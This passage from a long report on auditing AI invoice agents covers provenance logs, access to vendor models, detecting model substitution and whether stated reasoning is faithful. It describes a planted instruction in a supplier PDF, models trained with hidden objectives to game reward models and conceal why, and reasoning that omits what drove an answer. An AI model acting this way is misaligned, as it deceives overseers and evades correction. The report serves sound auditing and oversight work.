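| A tool result enters the prompt | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF | Source, level of trust, hash |
| The harness loads rules and memories | It loads an outdated policy | Hashes of the files it loaded |
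| A summary replaces older text | The summary omits a constraint | Constraints kept and dropped, link to the full text |
| The agent saves a memory | It saves a false claim | Source, and any check on it |
| The harness merges memories | "The supplier claims this price" becomes "this is the price" | Original entries and their authority |
| The agent acts | One approval authorises two payments | Arguments, approval, number of times used |
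| The harness undoes a step | Discarded text still affects the model | What it restored, including the model server's state |
| One agent gives work to another | The second agent gets too much authority | Task, permissions, result |

Shah and Kathrotia tested a prototype on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. They compared their records with two simpler kinds of log:

| Record | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step located |
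|---|---|---|---|
| Spans in OpenTelemetry's format | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Complete transfer records | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Without the links that show which piece of text came from which, the otherwise complete version located the faulty step in only 48.3% of cases. The comparison favours the proposed design because the planted faults were of six kinds that the extra fields are meant to reveal. The result shows that the missing information can matter a great deal, but a company's own faults may be of other kinds.

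### Finding the step that failed

Faults are harder to locate when nobody planted them. Who&When is a collection of logs from failed tasks in which several AI agents worked together. In the first tests on it, the best of three methods identified the step responsible for the failure in 14.2% of cases. A later method, DeFA, builds a graph of which events depended on which, then works backwards from the failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that DeFA was the most accurate of the methods evaluated on Who&When, both at identifying the responsible agent and at identifying the step, but they don't give its score.

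The step where the damage appears may not be the step that caused it. In the invoice trace, the money left the company at span K, but the agent had misread or ignored the receipt at span I. An investigator might also blame whoever designed an approval screen that didn't show the receipt. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of software repairs that passed their tests but left security weaknesses. The cause was rarely in the edit itself, and the people or models judging these cases agreed least about the cause when the trace contained only the finished file.

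The record therefore needs to include intermediate results. In another study they cite, researchers divided the diagnosis of computer-system faults into four stages and logged each one, so they could see which stage had failed, correct it and rerun the work from that point.

### When the logs are missing

Sometimes nobody kept the logs, or an employee pasted an agent's text into an email without the log. Nian and colleagues examined whether the text alone is enough to identify which of several agents wrote it. In the method they describe, each agent's word choices carry a slight statistical pattern that depends on a secret key, and an auditor with the keys can look for these patterns later.

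In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, its accuracy at identifying the right agent was between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods.

The company has to add these patterns while the model is writing, so the method can't help with older text. It also requires control over how the model picks its words, which a customer of a hosted model usually lacks. The reconstruction is also only partial. An auditor might establish which agent wrote "quantities agree with the delivery receipt" without learning which receipt it had fetched or whether anyone approved the payment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that no later analysis can add a field the system never captured.

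### What recording costs

Keeping good records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against the company's rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls. A model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. An invoice that needs three tool calls (to fetch the order, fetch the receipt and make the payment) would take about 25 milliseconds longer.

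False alarms would probably be a bigger burden. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the manufacturer's 30,000 tool calls a month would produce 360 false alarms for somebody to deal with.

Records that hold only identifiers, labels and hashes take up little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so keeping eleven for each of 10,000 invoices a month would take about 58 megabytes. Their fixed checks took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond. The PDFs, prompts and tool results need far more space, and any check that calls a model adds time and expense. Even so, the main cost is likely to be connecting all the systems an invoice passes through and paying people to read the records.

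### Keeping evidence and deleting data

Keeping the full text of a record preserves evidence but can also create a liability. Invoices contain names, bank details and negotiated prices, and the company may have to delete some of this information. A log of what each approver opened also lets an employer monitor its staff closely. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs to justify surveillance, and they recommend recording who reads the logs.

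Deleting a record's text breaks a simple hash chain, because nobody can then recompute the record's hash. The proposed remedy is to put only a hash of the text in the chain and keep the text in a separate store with tighter access, where the company can delete it without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records elsewhere.

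This protects the chain, but the hash is a poor substitute for the text. If the company deletes the delivery receipt, an auditor cannot tell from its hash that the warehouse received 460 units. If the warehouse still has a copy, she can hash that copy to confirm that it is the file the agent read. The copy must be identical, though, and exporting the receipt to a new PDF will usually change the hash.

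A plain hash may not keep the text secret either. Anyone who can list the likely values can hash each one and look for a match. A ten-digit account number has ten billion possible values, and a computer that tries ten million a second will get through them all in about 17 minutes. Shah and Kathrotia propose keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, so that outsiders cannot test guesses without a secret key. The company has that key, so it can still link a hash to an account number. Where a reviewer needs the full text or a rule requires it, they propose keeping it in an encrypted or restricted store. Fewer people then have access to the data, but the privacy problem remains.

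An agent with a long-term memory creates another conflict. Shah and Kathrotia's design requires the company to keep any conversation that fed into a stored memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can trace where the memory came from. If the company has to delete the conversation sooner, it should also delete or rebuild the memory.

For the invoice agent, a sensible compromise would be to keep the hashes, versions and approvals for as long as the company keeps its accounts, and the documents, prompts and tool results in a restricted store at least until the external auditor has finished with that year. If the documents were deleted after 20 days, under a limit like Microsoft's, the chain could still prove that a manager approved $12,000 before the agent paid it, but without the receipt nobody could tell that the company had paid for 40 units it never received.

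## What a customer can inspect in a vendor's model

Even a complete trace of an invoice's processing omits what happens inside each model call. The harness records the prompt and the answer, but the computation between them runs on the vendor's servers, and the customer sees only what the vendor returns.

### Five levels of access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that it learned in training. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while it handles one input. An auditor can establish different things depending on whether she can see these, or only the text that comes out:

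| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | What the model answered, how often it errs on test invoices, how its answer changes when she edits an invoice | How it behaves on inputs nobody has tried |
| Token probabilities | Whether a decision was a close call; better evidence of which model answered | Whether the likelier answer was right |
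| Stated reasoning | What reasons the model gave, and whether they match the documents | Whether those reasons produced the answer |
| Weights and activations | Which internal signals accompany an answer, and whether altering one alters the answer | Where the behaviour came from |
| Training data and development records | Where a behaviour may have come from, what the vendor tested and how it responded to failures | What happened to a particular invoice |

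Access at one of these levels does not guarantee access at another. A vendor might supply stated reasoning without token probabilities, and a company that downloads a model's weights usually gets little of the training data. Development records may also be sparse. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation of training data as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

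The usual names for these levels are confusing because "grey-box" has more than one meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for access to outputs only, "grey-box" for partial internal information such as token probabilities, "white-box" for full access to the weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" for access to development records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for a company that has its own logs, prompts and retrieved documents but not the vendor's weights. The manufacturer therefore has grey-box access to its invoice agent under the second definition, but perhaps only black-box access to the model inside it under the first. A contract that promises "grey-box access" should therefore list what the customer can inspect.

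Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial advisory firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be a corrupted document, an instruction hidden in a prompt, a weak check on the payment tool, a model update or poisoned training data. The firm can investigate the first three from its own logs and by replaying the components it controls, but only the vendor can examine the training data. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs has to infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

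Token probabilities would help the manufacturer find close calls. If the model gave "approve" a probability of 0.52 and "hold" 0.47, a small numerical difference might have reversed the decision, so a person should look at it. The probability is less informative when a model reasons before it answers. Its reasoning may already have led to a decision by the time it writes "approve", so the word can have a probability near 1 even though another run would have ended in "hold". Some customers can't get these numbers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's interface could return probabilities for the top 20 candidates at each step, while Anthropic's returned none.

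### Whether more access finds more problems

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. An auditor who can only query a model can find failures by triggering them, but she can't rule out the ones she hasn't triggered, because nobody can try every input. If the vendor filters inputs or outputs, she also can't test the model separately from the filters.

Access to a model's activations could provide a different sort of evidence. Suppose the manufacturer worries that its agent is more lenient when a supplier's email says "urgent". An auditor who sees only outputs can run pairs of invoices with and without the word and compare the decisions. If she can also see the activations, she could train a small program to detect from them whether the email said "urgent". If no such program succeeded, that would be a reason to think the word had no effect, even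 on untested invoices, but a successful one wouldn't show that the model used the word when deciding.

Others defend auditing by outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the necessary minimum because it gives evidence about how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who does such audits commercially, dismisses Casper and colleagues' paper as the work of academics writing about something that mostly happens outside universities. The defenders have a good case for ordinary business errors, because an auditor can measure how often an invoice agent is wrong by giving it invoices with known answers. Deeper access matters more for finding out why the agent is wrong, or finding a fault that nobody thought to test for.

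Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test in which one group of researchers deliberately trained a language model to have a hidden flaw, and four teams tried to find it. During training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. The first group taught the language model 52 invented errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why. The four teams didn't know this when they began investigating.

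Three teams found the explanation and the full list of errors, while the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. The successful teams broke through when they found the few training documents that described the errors. But VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that these teams had the weights as well as a sample of the data, so the exercise can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents.

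A larger comparison gives less support to internal access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model with various tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right:

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
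|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and alter activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, and have a helper model try many forced openings to answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have a helper make the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have a helper give the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to weights or activations, but they did need control over the exact text the model continues, which a hosted service may not offer. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points for those trained most strongly not to make admissions.

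Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this to how the investigator used the evidence. When researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In another case, an internal tool produced a directly relevant clue about programming competitions, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better one might do more with the same tools. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

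Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than customers do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grey-box access over several months for "moderate" assurance and white-box access over several years for "high" assurance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) maps similar levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and suggests that black-box access may be enough for a minor update. An accounts-payable customer is unlikely to get white-box access, but it could rely on one auditor's report written for many customers, as companies already do with payroll providers. The customer would also need evidence that the auditor had examined the same model the customer uses, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes statistical signatures for this.

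### Why a hosted decision may not be repeatable

Suppose the external auditor asks in January to rerun the agent on an invoice it approved the previous March. She may get a different answer even if the company has kept the prompt, the settings and every retrieved document.

The model may have changed. Vendors often offer a model under both a dated version and a general name that points to the newest version. If the harness used the general name, the January request may go to a model that didn't exist in March, and a log that records only that name won't show the change. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list vendors' silent updates among the main obstacles to reproducing a past result. The harness should request a dated version where one exists and record any version identifier the vendor returns.

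Vendors retire old versions of their models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preservation alone doesn't let customers run them. If the model a customer used in March has been withdrawn, an auditor would need the vendor's help to run it. A customer that gets notice of a retirement can rerun a sample of important cases while the old version is still available.

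The vendor may also route a request to a different model or variant, and the customer usually has no way to see this. Cai and colleagues note that a vendor might do so to save money or because the requested model is busy.

Server load can change an answer even when the model stays the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced most of this variation to the batching and rounding described earlier, because batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server. It rejected the popular explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will produce the same results.

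Researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The eighty different texts do not represent eighty different decisions, and both birthplaces they give are correct. An agent that first writes several pages of reasoning has many more chances to diverge between runs than one that writes only "approve" or "hold". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of processors or the processor version could alter answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

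Thinking Machines also wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, ordinary software completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The repeatable version, which the researchers had not yet heavily optimised, took 55 seconds, or 42 with an improved component. Customers can use this software on their own servers, but those using a hosted model depend on the vendor to offer something similar.

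An auditor can therefore conclude little from one rerun. If a rerun in January returns "hold", the March log showing an approval may still be accurate. If the same version of the model is available, she could run the invoice through it 100 times. Getting 97 holds and 3 approvals would suggest that the March approval was a chance error, while 100 approvals would suggest that the model makes this mistake consistently.

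### Whether the vendor serves the model it names

A provider could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. Suppose the provider does this for 1,000 of the manufacturer's 10,000 monthly invoices, and the cheaper model gets 12% wrong instead of 5%. The manufacturer would have 70 extra errors a month and couldn't tell which invoices the cheaper model had handled.

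A customer learns little by asking a model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models could often name their family or developer, but gave reliable technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" to the prompt. In earlier research, programs trained to recognise a model's writing style identified different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller versions of the same model with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues used such programs to tell models from their quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

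Statistical tests compare many answers from the provider with answers from a trusted copy. They have to allow for honest differences, because providers use different temperatures, add standing instructions or discourage repeated words, often without telling customers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for this:

1. The auditor sends the provider a set of prompts and collects the answers.
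2. She runs the named model on her own computer to calculate how surprising each answer is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the named model gives it.
3. She gives each answer a score:

   z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

4. She picks the one temperature that brings the scores closest to balancing around zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
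5. She counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, she flags the provider.

For example, if the named model would average a total surprise of 80, with a standard deviation of 10, an answer with a total surprise of 115 scores 3.5. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 1 in 740 answers from that model would score above 3, so a few answers from another model can stand out even when most of the batch came from the named one.

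The researchers tested 26 honest services and wrongly flagged each of them less than 7% of the time. They then mixed in answers from other models. The table shows how often the test detected a substitution affecting 10% of requests, when the named model was Qwen3.8-27B and the auditor sent 200 requests with the provider's usual settings:

| Model secretly used instead | Detected |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% |
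| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model of a different design | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model served by different companies, so detection depends on how a company runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. Doubling the number of requests raised detection to 93% in the fourth case but left it at 0% in the fifth. Two older tests detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison with short answers. One of them, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had done better than earlier methods in that paper's experiments, which did not require it to allow for such a wide range of honest settings.

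An audit with the new test cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor. But the test requires the weights of the named model, so a customer can't use it on a closed model such as GPT or Claude. It is also poorly suited to catching quantized versions, because the researchers counted some changes in precision as honest. A dishonest provider could also recognise likely test prompts and send them to the genuine model, a tactic that Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. Using real invoices as test prompts would make this harder.

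A customer of a closed model can still check whether the service has changed. The customer could run a fixed set of invoices through the model this month and again next month, then compare the answers. A clear difference would be a reason to question the vendor, but similar answers wouldn't prove that the vendor had served the named model in either month.

Hardware could provide stronger proof. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can sign a statement of which program it ran. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but it depends on vendors adopting it and may slow the service. In 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun still list reliable proof of a model's version as an open problem. Such proof also wouldn't settle the main business question of whether the model's decisions are correct, since the agreed version can still approve an invoice it should have rejected.

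### Stated reasoning as evidence

Stated reasoning looks like the evidence an auditor most wants, because it seems to explain a decision in plain language. But, as noted earlier, even a true reason may not have driven the decision. Suppose the agent approves an invoice because "quantities agree with the delivery receipt", and they do agree. To conclude that the agreement caused the approval, the auditor needs several separate claims:

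1. The model wrote that the quantities agreed.
2. The quantities did agree.
3. Under company policy, agreement is a good reason to approve.
4. The model would not have approved if the quantities had disagreed.

The auditor can confirm the first claim from the log, the second from the documents and the third from the policy. None of these establishes the fourth claim, about cause, because the agent might approve everything from that supplier and add a suitable reason afterwards. To find out, she needs access only to the agent's outputs, but she has to change the receipt to 460 units and run the invoice again, several times if the answers vary.

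Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They often test this by asking a question with and without a hint, selecting the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added cues to prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The suggested answer lowered accuracy the most, by about 36 percentage points in one model, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cues. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models used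 the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These results show that a detailed explanation can leave out the cause of an answer. They don't show how often this happens in current products, because the models tested were old and the questions came from exams. Newer models may be better or worse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

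The manufacturer could run the same experiment on its own agent. It might take 200 invoices that the agent normally holds and add a line to each email saying "the finance director has already agreed to this". Suppose 40 invoices switch to "approve" with the line, only 2 switch when the company reruns them without it, and 28 of the 40 justifications don't mention the line. Allowing for two chance switches, the line caused at least 26 approvals whose justifications omitted it.

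The experiment detects only the influences that somebody thought to plant, and a justification that mentions the planted line may still misrepresent how much it mattered. The result describes how the agent tends to behave, so it can't show what caused one approval in March. But the company learns how far its reviewers can rely on the agent's justifications, and which misleading lines the harness should remove before the model reads them.

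In Anthropic's auditing exercise, a model added chocolate to a sushi recipe because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When someone asked why, it gave the false reason that chocolate adds depth of flavour. That explanation is plausible, and a reader could not tell from the recipe that it was false.

### What vendors show of the reasoning

A customer may not see the model's full reasoning. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it would show ChatGPT users a summary and withhold the original. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, returned its reasoning in full. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May, citing misuse prevention in its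 documentation.

Vendors change these terms from one model to the next, so a company has to check the documentation for the version it uses. It should also record whether its log contains the full reasoning or a summary. If a summary omits the finance director's supposed agreement, an auditor can't tell whether the model left it out or the summariser did. OpenAI's monitoring argument has some merit, because a vendor that plans to publish a model's reasoning may train it to look acceptable, which could make it less revealing. But withholding the reasoning gives the vendor evidence that its customers don't have.

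### What open weights change

A company can avoid several of these problems by using a model with open weights, which anyone can download. It can keep the same version for as long as it likes, because no vendor can update or retire it. If it also keeps the prompts, settings and serving software, and that software is like Thinking Machines', it can reproduce a March answer in January. It can also see every token probability and run tests that require the model's weights.

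These advantages depend on who runs the model. If a company rents an open model from a hosting provider, it again relies on someone else's settings and honesty. *API-TAIL* checked 36 services that offered two open models and excluded ten because they served heavily compressed weights, documented adding their own instructions to the prompt, or ignored the temperature that the customer requested. Some disclosed these practices, which may suit many customers, but an auditor who reran an old prompt on the original model might get a different answer.

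Running a model also takes skilled staff and equipment, and the best open models may be less capable than the best closed ones.

Open weights also do not make a model's reasoning understandable. The weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as a list of rules for approving invoices. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and their investigator could use tools that examined its activations, but the investigator did best with tools that worked from the model's text. An open-weight model also usually comes without its full training data, which mattered so much in Anthropic's exercise. Open weights are therefore much more useful for establishing what happened than why.

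### What interpretability tools can add

Interpretability tools are meant to turn a model's activations into something people can understand. One of the most common, the sparse autoencoder, splits them into "features", patterns that tend to become active around a particular topic. The best team in Anthropic's exercise used features to find the crucial training documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning could find the same kind of documents just as well.

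Features were more useful for explaining a particular answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar text found only other recipes. The autoencoder showed that features connected with reward models' errors were also active. The researchers switched these features on and off and found that they partly caused the model to add chocolate. This is stronger evidence of cause than the model's own explanation because the researchers tested the effect of changing the features.

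A tool that uses a model's activations can also suggest what to test. One of the *AuditBench* models was biased against AI regulation. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that used only the model's text, so the company would have gained more from better questions than from access to the activations.

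These tools are not yet well suited to ordinary business audits. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that researchers usually design them to explain a model's general behaviour, not to reconstruct a past incident with evidence that would survive a challenge in court. Systems also rarely save activations, which are otherwise lost soon after a model answers. A company with open weights and a complete record could recompute them later, but it would need the vendor to do this for a closed model.

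For the short delivery, a specialist could replay the saved prompt, look for features that were active when the model wrote "quantities agree", and switch them off one at a time. She might discover that the word "complete" in the supplier's email led the model to make the error. The company could then test that idea easily by editing the word in a few hundred invoices and counting the changed decisions. It could find the overpayment without any of this, because a line of ordinary code can compare 500 with 460.

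## Whether reviewers catch more errors when they are shown more

Traces, token probabilities and stated reasoning reduce undetected errors only if they help a reviewer notice what is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from an AI system, showing some of them extra information about it, and counting the mistakes they accept. The extra information often makes no difference, and sometimes people do worse with it. It helps most when it makes the answer quick to check.

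### A transparent model whose mistakes were harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

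One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula doesn't compare bathrooms with bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high, and a careful person would choose a lower price. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the model less than people who couldn't. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

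| Experiment | People | What was different | How much less people corrected the visible formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction first | 0.37 |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | 0.00 |

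Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit that explanation, because the gap disappeared when people had already considered the apartment for themselves or when a message drew attention to it.

People who saw the two-factor formula did get better at guessing what price the model would give, although they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments. The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so the results may not apply to trained accounts staff. Still, the results show that a company shouldn't assume that displaying a system's workings is harmless.

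### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that always following it would not be the best strategy.

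Everyone who received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. For the law questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for each option, right or wrong. These arguments are similar to what a language model produces when it justifies an invented match.

People working alone were 82% accurate on the beer reviews, and the AI was 84% accurate. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were 89% accurate. Also showing them an explanation of the answer made no significant difference (88%). Explanations gave no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

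The overall averages combine opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this may have taught them to rely on the AI less.

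### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. People have little reason to use an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze.

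The AI was simulated and suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. A maze that size takes a long time to solve, but following a highlighted path through it is much easier.

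In later studies, over-reliance fell when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted path through a maze, for example, was easier to check than a written list of moves such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace themselves. Over-reliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers. Both results fit the model described earlier, in which reviewers check more when errors are quicker to find or when missing them has worse consequences.

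The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. An invoice agent can falsely write "quantities agree with the delivery receipt", and nothing in the sentence will show that it is false.

The 2026 language model experiments by Irons and colleagues and in *PaperTrail*, described earlier, also suggest that checkable evidence is more useful than an explanation, though people don't always act on the evidence.

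Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, written with Daniel Weld, offers a general account of such results. It holds that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper sorts 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this, and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? |
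|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but it also did so without the explanation |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The evidence for this striking pattern is weaker than it looks in the table. The paper classified studies whose results were already known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement. The group that supports the positive half of the claim contains only five results.

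On this account, it matters little whether an explanation reflects what really produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning would then be a less serious problem for a line reviewer, who doesn't need to know why the agent approved an invoice if she can quickly establish that the approval was wrong. An internal auditor who wants to predict how the agent will handle new invoices does need to know why, and Fok accepts that faithful explanations may help with that kind of work.

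### Two screens for the same invoice

Suppose the agent recommends paying for the short delivery. The approval screen might show a paragraph saying that the supplier is on the approved list, the price matches order 7731, and the quantities agree with the delivery receipt. Each reason is relevant and clearly written, but the reviewer can't tell from the paragraph that the quantities don't actually agree. To check, she has to find the receipt, open it and locate the right line.

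A comparison screen has less to read:

| Order 7731 | Billed | Ordered | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 500 | 500 | 460 |

The last figure appears next to an image of the receipt line it came from. If finding and reading the receipt takes three minutes per invoice and reading the comparison takes twenty seconds, checking the month's 10,000 invoices takes 500 hours with the paragraph and about 56 hours with the comparison.

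The comparison works only if the software takes 460 from the receipt itself. If it uses the agent's summary, the screen may show 500 in all three columns and make the error more convincing. The image of the receipt guards against this, as long as the software has found the right receipt.

A mismatch also isn't enough to decide whether to pay. A path through a wall shows that the suggested route is wrong, but another route may reach the same exit. Similarly, another receipt may show that the other 40 units arrived two days later. A match doesn't rule out other problems, such as an outdated approval policy.

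For some invoices, neither screen would be enough. If a contractor bills for 30 hours of maintenance and nobody kept a timesheet, there is no figure to put in the last column. Fok makes the same point about tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where no explanation available at the time can verify the answer. The company could still have the comparison screen show an empty cell, which is better than a paragraph that doesn't mention the missing figure.

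### How many planted errors reviewers find

People miss many errors even when the full document is in front of them. *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers. On average, reviewers reported 2.6 of the nine in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training had only a small effect. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may stop listing others, so the trial probably understates how many errors some reviewers noticed.

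AI reviewers have scored higher on some tests of this kind. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Newer models may score higher. The BMJ's reviewers read different papers with different errors, so these scores don't show that the AI systems were better reviewers.

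Together, the eleven systems caught 93 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, for example, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. Omissions are harder to notice than wrong figures because the reviewer has nothing on the page to compare with the evidence and has to know what should have been there.

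High scores may also come with a lot of extra reading. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check how many were correct.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught.

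Their results also show the effect of giving an AI reviewer more evidence. Three of the systems used much the same detailed instructions, but had different access to tools and sources. They caught these shares of the errors in the astrophysics papers:

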